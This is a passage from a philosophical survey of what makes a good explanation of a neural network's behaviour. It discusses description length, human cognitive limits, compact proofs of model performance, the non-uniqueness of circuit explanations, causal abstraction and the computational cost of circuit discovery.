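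In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a more mechanical criterion called simulatability. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that no family of models meets it automatically, since a linear model with thousands of terms may be harder to step through than a compact neural network. An explanation meets the criterion if a person can use it to work out the model's output from the input. This version tests only outputs, so the add-and-subtract account of clock sums could pass despite being wrong about the mechanism.

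Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2018) connects understanding with brevity. According to the summary in *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, that yield useful information about the phenomenon at a smaller description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something, given what the reader already knows. Johannes Kepler gained understanding in this sense when he replaced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations with three short laws.

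Queloz and Beckmann accept the connection but deny that the two things are identical. To understand a domain, they say, is to have a mental model of how its parts hang together. Such a model makes new facts less surprising, and whatever a person can predict she doesn't need to store. They write the aim of forming a model *M* of some data *D* as minimising

*L*(*D* | *M*) + λ*L*(*M*)

where *L* is length in bits. *L*(*D* | *M*) is what somebody who has the model would still need to write down because the model fails to predict it. *L*(*M*) is the length of the model itself, and λ determines how much that length counts.

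Suppose the short explanation of surname copying takes 200 bits to state and leaves 500 bits of the network's behaviour unpredicted, while the long one takes 600 bits and leaves 200. A lower total is better, so the short explanation is better if λ is 1 (700 against 800), and the long one is better if λ is 0.5 (500 against 600). Anyone who uses this formula in a theory of explanation therefore needs to explain how λ is set. Queloz and Beckmann connect the penalty on length with the limits of human cognition, but they also say that different contexts may call for different values. A physicist looking for a unifying law has reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture has reason to set it lower, so λ depends on the reader's purposes as well as her capacity.

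### A standard that all readers share

Human limits are attractive as a standard for explanations because they vary much less than human purposes. An engineer may want to predict a model's behavior in the morning and repair the model in the afternoon, but her working memory stays roughly the same. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the limit is tighter for calculations with several steps. If a good explanation is one that a person with this limit can follow, two researchers with opposed aims should be able to agree on which explanations are good.

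Lipton admitted that "a reasonable time" is vague, but he thought the limits of human cognition kept this vagueness within several orders of magnitude. Large networks exceed even that margin. A person checking a thousand operations per second instead of one would still need about eleven years to follow GPT-3's computation of a single token. Both fast and slow readers will therefore reject the full trace as too long, but they may well disagree about whether an explanation with forty parts is too long.

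*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) contains an attempt to write down a shared limit for explanations that consist of logical rules. It treats a human learner as somebody searching through the possible sets of rules. If there are *p* predicates, *m* templates for a rule and at most *j* conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is

*m*ⁿ*p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

With five predicates, two templates and two conditions, there are 250 possible single rules, 62,500 pairs and more than fifteen million triples. The proposed limit is the largest such space whose rules every member of a given group can still comprehend. This limit depends on the group but not on what its members want to do with the rules. A class of logicians would presumably have a higher limit than a class of ten-year-olds.

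Queloz and Beckmann doubt that limited memory alone could explain the human taste for brevity. Limited memory rules out models that are too large to retain or to manipulate in thought, but a model can be small enough for that without being as compact as Kepler's laws. They attribute the rest of the taste for brevity to social life. Experts need to show others quickly that they know what they are doing, and teachers need to convey their knowledge in conversation, where they can say only so much. If they are right, some of the need for brevity that seems to come from a cognitive limit comes instead from a purpose, though one that nearly everybody has and that does not change with each research project.

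### Explaining and interpreting

Defenders of manageability should not overstate its importance. Over Páez's objection, Erasmus and colleagues hold that a longer derivation still explains. If we use several detailed laws instead of one general law to explain why a steel bearing moves towards a magnet, the premises become, in their words, "less manageable", but the conclusion still follows. They make the same case for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations, for example that a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

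Erasmus and colleagues explicitly limit this thesis to whether something is an explanation at all. They say that extra complexity can make an explanation worse, or even make it a bad one. Their argument therefore refutes the claim that the trace of GPT-2 small explains nothing, but it doesn't refute the strong form of manageability, which is about the quality of an explanation. Their view also allows that people can explain things they cannot understand. Understanding, they hold, requires an explanation and a further condition that depends partly on the person, and complexity can prevent her from meeting that condition.

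They propose interpretation as a remedy, and define it as doing something to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one. A researcher can do this by explaining only part of the network's behaviour. For example, a network that computes absolute values returns its input when the input is positive, so "it returns its input" is an easier explanation of what it does with positive numbers. She can also approximate the network's function *f* with a simpler function *g*, keeping the squared difference (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² small across the inputs. Or she can keep the premises and the conclusion and look for a shorter route between them. They give Georges Gonthier's computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map as an example of a route too long to hold in mind.

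On this view, the trace of GPT-2 small is a true explanation that has not yet been interpreted, and "the model suppresses the repeated name" is what a reader might get by interpreting it. This is a sensible way to separate truth from readability. But restricting or approximating an explanation discards information, and a researcher can't tell from manageability alone when to stop. By that criterion, a shorter explanation is always better, even if it ends up saying nothing. A second criterion has to count against shortening, and λ is again the weight between the two.

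### The reader's concepts and a bet on human understanding

Readers also bring different concepts to an explanation, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations "theory-laden" as well as value-laden. They think researchers cannot avoid relying on theory by letting the data decide. Although nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which features to find, anyone who trains one assumes that the network represents features as directions and that only a few are active at a time. Two common designs, which keep only the largest coefficients or only those above a threshold, add the assumption that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Researchers may adopt such assumptions because they expect networks to satisfy them, or because they expect the results to be easier for people to understand.

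Teaching can fill some gaps between a reader's concepts and a network's, but perhaps not all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if the network relies on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. If important alien concepts are common, interpretability research may be unable to reach its goal. The opposing conjecture, their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans can understand everything (in the strong version) or most things (in the weak version) important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence. "Suitable" here means that the intelligence contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. Their analogy is that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps one general explainer can understand any other.

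The strong version of the principle assumes the human reader has enough time, as well as concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. It could therefore be true even if nobody could follow an explanation of a large network in a working lifetime. It doesn't settle whether people can understand networks with the time and memory they actually have, which is what a defender of manageability wants to know.

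Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They say researchers should consider changing direction if somebody makes a convincing case against even the weak version. Much of the field already assumes something like the principle. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says mechanistic interpretability is guided by a belief that networks have a human-understandable mechanistic description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* defines the field as techniques for "succinctly explaining" what networks do, though defining it that way is no evidence that succinct explanations exist.

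One reason for hope is that people can cope with large subjects by arranging them in nested groups, as libraries and company organisation charts do. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) shows how much this helps. Someone who considers *N* items one at a time may have to look at all of them. If she can handle *C* items at once and arranges the *N* items in nested groups, she needs about log_*C* *N* levels and looks at no more than *C* items on each. With groups of seven, ten levels are enough for GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters, so she can find any one of them by looking at no more than seventy items.

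The calculation assumes that somebody has already found sensible groups, and finding an item is easier than following how millions of items interact. Hierarchy helps a reader understand a network only if she can describe what each group does without constantly examining the others. It is unclear whether networks divide up like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that an analysis often identifies one pathway without showing whether others contribute to the behaviour, and that most methods for finding circuits explain a single generated token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise, which could equally be due to concepts alien to humans or to methods that are still immature.

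### Testing whether a reader has grasped it

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) tried to account for the audience without making explanation subjective. Kim imagines a kindergartner who asks why his brother has Down's syndrome and receives a research paper about chromosome 21. The paper is correct, but the boy learns nothing from it, and Kim thinks an explanation of an AI system that fails its users in this way is pointless. But if explanations were judged only by their effect on the audience, hypnotising cancer doctors into trusting a diagnostic system might count as a good explanation.

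Kim's grasp-ability test therefore has three conditions. The reader must be able to answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation must be reasonably accurate, though it need not be true in every detail. Finally, the reader's correct answers must not be due to luck.

In one of Kim's examples, a bank's system turns down a mortgage applicant from a racial minority. The bank discovers that the system has learned to link African American names with poor postcodes, and poverty with poor repayment, and the bank tells the applicant this. To test the explanation, an examiner asks the applicant what would have happened if his name had sounded white, and offers two answers. Someone guessing has a 50% chance of being right, so Kim recommends varying the question. Someone guessing on ten independent questions of this kind has about a one in a thousand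 chance of getting them all right.

This is clearly better than asking people whether they feel enlightened, and Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each domain. But somebody has to choose the "context-relevant" questions, and another of Kim's examples shows how much can depend on that choice. A system labels a red bird a cardinal and not a scarlet tanager, because a tanager would have black wings. Kim says that if the bird did have black wings, the right answer is that it would be less likely to be a cardinal. Kim treats the answer that it would be more likely to be a scarlet tanager as wrong, although the explanation seems to support it, so a reader who understood the explanation perfectly could fail.

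### Five objections

A zip file is shorter than the document it encodes, but nobody can read it. If understanding were only compression, the zip file should be more illuminating than the document. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that explanations are compressions that facilitate understanding. That is surely right, but it cannot serve as a test, because we would already need to know which compressions people understand. Queloz and Beckmann reply more informatively that a zip program exploits patterns in the notation, such as repeated strings. A stenographer who rewrote Brahe's catalogue in shorthand would also make it shorter, but would be no better at predicting the position of Venus.

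Queloz and Beckmann's own example from logic shows that this reply is incomplete. In 1917 Jean Nicod derived the propositional logic of *Principia Mathematica* from a single axiom with one connective, "not both". This compression captures something deep about its subject, but it is very hard to reason with. "*A* if and only if *B*" takes three symbols in ordinary notation and twenty-three in Nicod's, not counting brackets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the simplicity gained in the axioms is lost in use, unless one's purpose is to study logic itself.

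So a measure of manageability has to include the effort of using an explanation as well as its length. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes such a measure for logic programs, a "cognitive cost" based on the number of symbols a person has to hold in working memory while carrying out the program. Standard measures of complexity leave this effort out. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which bases a theory of interpretability on description length, acknowledges that these measures assume unlimited computing capacity and are a poor model of human beings.

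Another worry is that an explanation can be easy to follow but false. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that a key challenge for the field is distinguishing explanations that reflect a model's computations from narratives that people have imposed on it. Some philosophers are less worried. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, grants that methods for explaining AI systems often put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism, but argues that this is broadly right. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that people have always explained one another's decisions without knowing anything about the brain's computational structure.

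That point is fair for a patient who asks for the grounds of a medical decision. It does not help somebody who asks which heads made the model write "Mary", because her question is about the model's internal structure. For such questions, the obvious reply is to require faithfulness and use manageability only to rank the explanations that are faithful. Kim's accuracy condition works this way, but Kim allows some leeway, since a picture of humans descending from apes may help a kindergartner understand evolution even though humans and apes share an ancestor. Human limits do not determine how much inaccuracy to allow.

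The feeling of understanding also misleads people, as Salmon warned. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it often comes from overconfidence and hindsight. Carl Craver goes further and treats an explanation as part of the causal structure of the world. In a passage that Erasmus and colleagues quote, he says there is no question of explanations being good or bad: "They just are." Erasmus and colleagues answer that this view makes every existing network automatically explainable and is irrelevant to what people want when they ask for explainable AI.

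The better reply to Salmon and Trout is that manageability concerns an ability, not a feeling. In Kim's example, a climate scientist tells her young son that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet. He may say that he understands, but if all he can do is repeat her words, he doesn't. De Regt's criterion is also an ability. Crook and Kästner measure a person's grasp of a phenomenon by whether she can make rough predictions about it, answer a broad range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to. The reply works only if someone tests the readers, because a researcher who rereads her own explanation and finds it clear is still relying on a feeling.

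People also differ in their training and tools. Erasmus and colleagues stress that what the engineer of a network understands may mean nothing to a radiologist who uses it. Some of this variation is consistent with a shared limit on how many items people can hold in mind. An expert may treat "a head that suppresses repeated names" as one item where a novice sees hundreds of numbers, so two people with the same capacity can follow explanations of very different sizes. Pen and paper also help. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* observes that a person can hold the rules of addition in their head but not the partial sums of a long calculation, so they write the sums down.

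Capacity still matters, but these facts mean that a usable standard has to specify the reader's training, tools and time. Crook and Kästner think scientific understanding draws on knowledge distributed among many sources. Perhaps nobody on a research team needs to follow a whole explanation if different specialists can follow its parts, though somebody would still need to understand how the parts fit together. In that case, the strong form of manageability is a claim about a team's capacity, which can grow.

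The last objection is that "following" an explanation may presuppose a task. According to *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), people give every explanation with some outcome in mind, and no explanation is neutral. The criteria for following an explanation support this objection, since each sets a different task. Lipton's reader has to compute the output, de Regt's has to see rough consequences without computing, and Kim's has to answer questions about altered cases. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, somebody who knows only that the model writes whichever name has appeared once can predict "Mary" but cannot say which heads to ablate to stop the model from writing it.

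A defender of manageability can reply by testing readers on a wide range of tasks. Queloz and Beckmann say that people value understanding because it is a sign of robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones. If the same explanation helped readers most with nearly every task, it would hardly matter which task anyone had in mind. But nothing about human memory guarantees that one explanation will be best for every task. The limits of memory make some explanations, such as the full trace, useless to an unaided human for almost any task, but they don't determine how the remaining explanations rank.

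### When the reader is an AI system

An AI system could also read an explanation of a network and act on it. Suppose a program uses the forty-component explanation of surname copying to switch the copying off cleanly, but no engineer can follow the list. The limits of human memory are no reason to call the list a bad explanation for that job. Calling it bad would require a separate argument that explanations are for people.

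AI readers also have limits. A language model's working memory is largely its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A window of a million tokens would hold only 0.4 per cent of the trace of the operations GPT-2 small performs to produce a single token, even if each operation took up only one token. The model could write a program to search the rest, as a person might use paper. Capacity therefore matters for AI readers too, but theirs depends on how engineers build them and can change with the next release. Human limits seemed to provide a fixed standard because they vary little between people or over time. For AI readers, the standard is only that an explanation should suit its reader.

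Human limits matter again when people have to decide whether to trust the AI reader. Queloz and Beckmann observe that a record of past success takes a long time to compile and may be a poor guide to performance in new conditions, so people also test for understanding by asking for the principle behind an answer or posing a hard case. An expert has to be able to answer briefly. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems trained only for predictive accuracy to develop what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate, because nothing in that training requires them to demonstrate or teach what they have learned. If an AI reader gave ten thousand interacting reasons for declaring a network safe, its human supervisors would have little besides its record by which to judge it.

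In that case, the supervisors need to be able to follow the reason for trusting the reader, but perhaps not the explanation of the network. Similarly, mathematicians cannot hold all of Gonthier's proof in mind, but they can examine the much smaller program that checks each step. Somebody who wants only a safe network might reasonably settle for this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more from interpretability. They worry about a future built on knowledge that no human understands, and they hope that interpretability can turn machine knowledge into human knowledge. An explanation that only a machine can read would not achieve that aim, however useful it was to the machine.

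## Formal results on simplicity, uniqueness and the cost of finding explanations

If a formula could measure how good an explanation is, nobody would need to consider the asker's purposes or the reader's memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give formulas for most of their explanatory virtues so that researchers can compare explanations more objectively. They regard the virtues as reliable signs of truth, which would make them reasons to believe an explanation. The virtues include simplicity and being hard to vary, and the full trace of a network has neither.

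### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. Conciseness is its description length, written |*E*|_*B* for an explanation *E* and a background theory *B*. Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Lower is better on all three, but the measures can rank explanations differently.

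Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. One explanation of its behaviour is a lookup table with the answer for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. Another explanation is the rule "(a + b) mod 113", which has fifteen characters and takes 120 bits at eight bits per character.

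The rule is about seven hundred times more concise than the table. Parsimony does not clearly separate the two, because the table could count as one entity or as 12,769, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi call parsimony slippery. The table can also score differently on conciseness and complexity. A code that uses only how often each answer occurs cannot shorten the table, since every answer occurs exactly 113 times, but a one-line program can print the whole table.

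Because of the background theory *B*, conciseness still depends on the reader. The rule takes 120 bits only for a reader who knows what "mod" means. Somebody who knows only ordinary arithmetic needs something like "add the numbers; if the sum is 113 or more, subtract 113", which takes 448 bits. Somebody who already knows that the network adds modulo some prime below 128 needs only about five bits, to pick out one of the 31 such primes. Background knowledge can even make the table more concise than the rule. If the reader has a manual with the table printed in it, "see page 7" conveys the table in 80 bits.

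Using the shortest program as the measure does not fully remove this dependence, because the program's length varies with the programming language. A standard theorem limits the difference between any two languages to a constant. That constant hardly matters for very long explanations, but for short ones it can exceed the difference in length between two rival explanations. The length of the shortest program also cannot be computed in general.

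So these measures depend on what the reader knows, not on what she wants or how much she can hold in mind, and they directly support neither the interest-relative account nor manageability. A defender of the ontic account could let *B* be current accepted science, much as Lloyd and Anderson did to exclude astrological explanations. The description length would then be the same for everyone, although accepted science still contains little about neural networks.

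Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider local decodability, the ability to retrieve one part of an explanation without consulting the rest. The lookup table has this virtue because each entry answers one question. Someone who needs a single sum and doesn't want to do the arithmetic may reasonably prefer the table, while a programmer who wants to reproduce the network's behaviour will prefer the rule.

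### A formula for being hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define being hard to vary with the formula

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this function, so that no small edit would raise its score.

If we measure complexity by the description lengths above and use base-2 logarithms, the rule scores −120, because it predicts every answer with certainty, giving a log accuracy of 0, and takes 120 bits to describe. Adding an exception for one pair would make the rule longer and wrong for that pair. Removing "mod 113" would shorten it but make it wrong for nearly half the pairs.

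The table scores about −87,000. Deleting one entry and guessing that answer at random lowers both complexity and log accuracy by 6.8 bits, so the score stays the same. The same holds for deleting every entry, so by this formula the table is exactly as good as having no explanation and guessing every answer.

The formula gives accuracy and complexity equal weight, which is like setting λ to 1 in Queloz and Beckmann's formula. One reason for this choice doesn't depend on readers' limits. When both terms are in bits, the score (without its minus sign) is the length of a message that states the explanation and then corrects whatever it fails to predict. But people who ask how a network works are seldom trying to transmit its outputs in as few bits as possible, so they may have no reason to adopt this weight.

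The ranking also depends on how much data there is. A list of ten answers takes 68 bits, which is shorter than the rule. The rule is shorter only when there are eighteen or more answers, so somebody has to decide how much of the network's behaviour the explanation should cover. Two completely different explanations can also both be hard to vary, because a local maximum only has to be better than its close neighbours.

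### Behaviour and mechanism

The rule scores so well because the data so far consist only of outputs. It would score the same for a network that used waves, like the small transformer in the 2023 study. If the network had memorised the answers, the table would describe its mechanism more accurately, and the rule would only summarise its behaviour. This casts some doubt on the claim that simplicity is a sign of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

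One remedy is to include the network's activations in the data. The rule predicts none of them, so a longer explanation that predicts them could score higher. But no short explanation predicts activations exactly, so we again face Vaintrob's problem of choosing a scale of precision.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Another approach is to ask how much an explanation helps in proving that a network performs well. In an early study, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. They trained each transformer to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

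The explanation is short: the head pays more attention to larger numbers, and it copies what it attends to. When a number goes up by one, the attention it receives grows about 3.4 times. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove statements of the form

average score of the network over all inputs ≥ *b*

where *b* is a guaranteed minimum, in this case for accuracy. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates *b* from the network's weights, and the other is a mathematical argument that this program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this kind. They measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

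A person who understands nothing about the network can still prove its exact accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, but this brute-force proof is extremely long. A shorter proof separates the network into paths, such as the one that determines where to attend and the one that copies. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a network that is correct on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers must be correct on the others too. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They skip most of the remaining combinations and assume the worst case for those they skip.

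| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Time at one operation per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 4.5 million years |
| Uses the separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | just over a year |
| Also uses the account of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 24 days |

Shorter proofs give looser guarantees, but they also tend to leave less of the network unexplained, as measured by the number of free parameters still needed to describe its behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold. This number falls from about 2³⁰ for brute force to about 2¹³ for the shortest proof in the table. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. In the family of proofs where this trend was clearest, the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. Gross and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

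This improves on counting bits, because the explanation has to be right about the weights and a machine can check the proof without a human reader. But the method scores each explanation on two things, how short its proof is and how tight the proof's bound is. An explanation that does better on both is better overall. Otherwise the method doesn't rank them. An engineer who has to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy cannot use a proof that guarantees only 70 per cent, however short it is. A researcher who wants to know whether she has understood the attention head may learn more from that shorter proof. Which explanation is better then depends on what each of them wants it for. Somebody also had to decide to guarantee accuracy on uniformly random sequences.

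Manageability matters less here, because nobody would spend 24 days following even the shortest proof by hand. A person instead follows the explanation about attending and copying, together with the general argument, and the number of operations doesn't measure the length of either.

A true explanation can also yield a poor guarantee. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, each error was small. But they had to assume that the errors could combine in the worst possible way, which made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. In that case, someone could be right about the main mechanism and still be unable to prove that the rest of the network doesn't matter.

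*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later researchers obtained useful guarantees for modular addition and other group operations, and that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. As part of this work, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to unify the contradictory explanations that two teams had published for the same task. The main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

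### How many explanations pass the same tests

More than one explanation of the same behaviour may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

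They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. When they ran each circuit without the rest of the network, 85 circuits gave all the right answers. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels on average, making about 45,500 explanations in all. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for them in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 mappings.

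The same neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only those above 1.5. The next layer may rule out one of these interpretations, but a great many combinations remained possible in the XOR network.

As Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

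These results are counts from toy networks rather than a theorem, so they prove that the usual tests can fail to pick out one explanation, but not that they must fail for a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. For language models, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that different ways of doing circuit analysis can produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

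The counts probably exaggerate the real disagreement. If a circuit still works with an idle neuron added, it counts as two circuits. Two circuits that each work alone may both be real, because the network may do the same job twice, and a complete explanation would then mention both. An ontic theorist can also say that the neuron with three activation levels encodes the number of true inputs, and that OR and AND are two rough summaries of this. But each such refinement adds detail, and an explanation that keeps every detail just reproduces the computational trace.

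Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter tests, including a requirement to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. Citing van Fraassen and Achinstein, they also describe a pragmatic response, on which several explanations are acceptable as long as they help people predict or control the network. The asker's interests matter here, because any one of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the answers, but stopping the network from computing XOR requires knowing about all the circuits that could do it. Choosing the most manageable explanation would rule out the larger circuits and the more elaborate readings, but would not decide among those of equal size.

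### When any algorithm fits any network

Méloux and colleagues looked for algorithms in their network using a test from the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated mechanism. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to protect the field from "just-so" stories. To apply the test, a researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with a group of variables in the network, then checks that changing the variable has the same effect as changing the group.

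One explanation of a network might be that it adds two numbers and then subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The intermediate variable in this explanation is the sum before any subtraction. For the inputs 50 and 90, the sum is 140 and the answer is 27. To test the explanation, a researcher runs the network on 3 and 4, then patches the activations that supposedly encode the sum into the run on 50 and 90. If she has matched the variable to the right activations, the network should now answer 7. The explanation's score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

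To find the sum in the activations, she needs a map from activations to the values of the variable. Most researchers use linear maps, but the theory doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily powerful. So unless the maps are restricted, passing the test isn't evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

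In the addition example, suppose every pair of inputs produces different activations in some layer. A powerful enough map can recover the two numbers from those activations and add them, even if the network never calculates the sum. If the researcher then copies the whole layer's activations from the run on 3 and 4 into another run, the network outputs 7, as the explanation predicts, and the researcher can mistake the map's addition for the network's.

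Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks encode features linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without this assumption, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Each of the three accounts could justify the linear limit. A person can picture a direction more easily than an arbitrary function, and an engineer can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. The ontic reason is that each layer starts by multiplying the activations it receives by its weights, so it has direct access to whatever they encode linearly. A map that does much more computation than the next layer is therefore suspect.

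The ontic reason is the best of the three, because the gap in the theorem concerns what the network computes. Even a map that is convenient for an engineer and easy to picture can yield a sum that the network never uses. But this reason depends on how networks encode information, which is an empirical question that we can't settle with a theorem about causal abstraction.

### The claim of one ideal explanation

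These results bear on the claim that every trained network has a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the claim with a version of the No Miracles argument, which Putnam made famous. According to this argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. By the same reasoning, they argue that a network that does well on new inputs probably contains structures that correspond to the world, and that an explanation that predicts the network's activations at every layer probably comes close to describing those structures.

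This may show that a successful explanation is likely to be approximately true, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed. In the XOR network, thousands of explanations got perfect scores, and according to Méloux and colleagues most of them were incompatible. Evidently an explanation doesn't have to be true to get a perfect score on those tests. Méloux and colleagues also note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities.

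Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that their test is stricter, since it requires an explanation to predict the activations at every layer, and that XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network that computes it has little chance to generalise. Both points are fair, but uniqueness for larger networks remains a conjecture. Although the full trace for a given input is unique, the ur-explanation is supposed to describe the structures the network has learned, and nobody has proved that only one description of those structures is correct.

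### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if one circuit is the best explanation, finding it may take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴ sets (about 2 × 10⁴³). Nobody can test them all, so researchers need a method that avoids most of the search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied when such methods exist.

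They classified many requests for a circuit by how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the network. Many are intractable, including the request for the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. This means that if the P ≠ NP conjecture is true, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer them efficiently in every case. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. Many of these requests remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

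The results concern the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network without attention. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, so the shortcuts researchers use may often find good circuits, but researchers generally can't guarantee that a particular circuit is the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents work on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

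Some more modest tasks are tractable. One is to find a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. To find one among 144 heads, a researcher can list the heads in any order and remove them from the front. The behaviour is intact with no heads removed, and we can suppose it is gone with all of them removed, so removing some head along the way must break it. She can find such a head in about eight tests by repeatedly halving the interval, and the circuit is that head and all those after it. This circuit may contain many heads it does not need, and a different order may give a different circuit.

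Checking a circuit thoroughly can also be expensive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a criterion called completeness. It requires that for every subset *K* of the circuit *C*, the difference

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

is small, where *M* is the whole network, *F* measures performance on the behaviour, and ∖ *K* means "with *K* removed". In other words, the circuit and the network should respond in the same way to the same damage. A circuit with only twenty components has more than a million subsets.

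Which request is worth making depends partly on the asker's interests. The circuit from eight tests is enough for somebody who wants any working circuit to study, but somebody who has to be sure that nothing else in the network can produce the behaviour needs something much closer to completeness, and may not be able to get it. This difficulty comes from the computer time the search takes, not from the limits of human memory. A circuit with five components could be easy to follow and still be infeasible to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this, since their Principle of Explanatory Optimism does not imply that good explanations are easy to find.

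## Evidence from circuits

Researchers who publish a circuit have to decide how large it can be, how closely it must match the network, and which parts of the network to leave out. Few of them defend these decisions with a theory of explanation, but their decisions still show what they expect an explanation to do.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit behind the Mary-and-John example in GPT-2 small, a model already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. Wang and colleagues used fifteen templates to generate sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which means odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

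They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. Like activation patching, it copies a head's activation from a run on another sentence, but the change reaches only the parts of the network the researcher chooses, which isolates the head's direct effect on them. The other sentence had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so nothing in it favored any one name.

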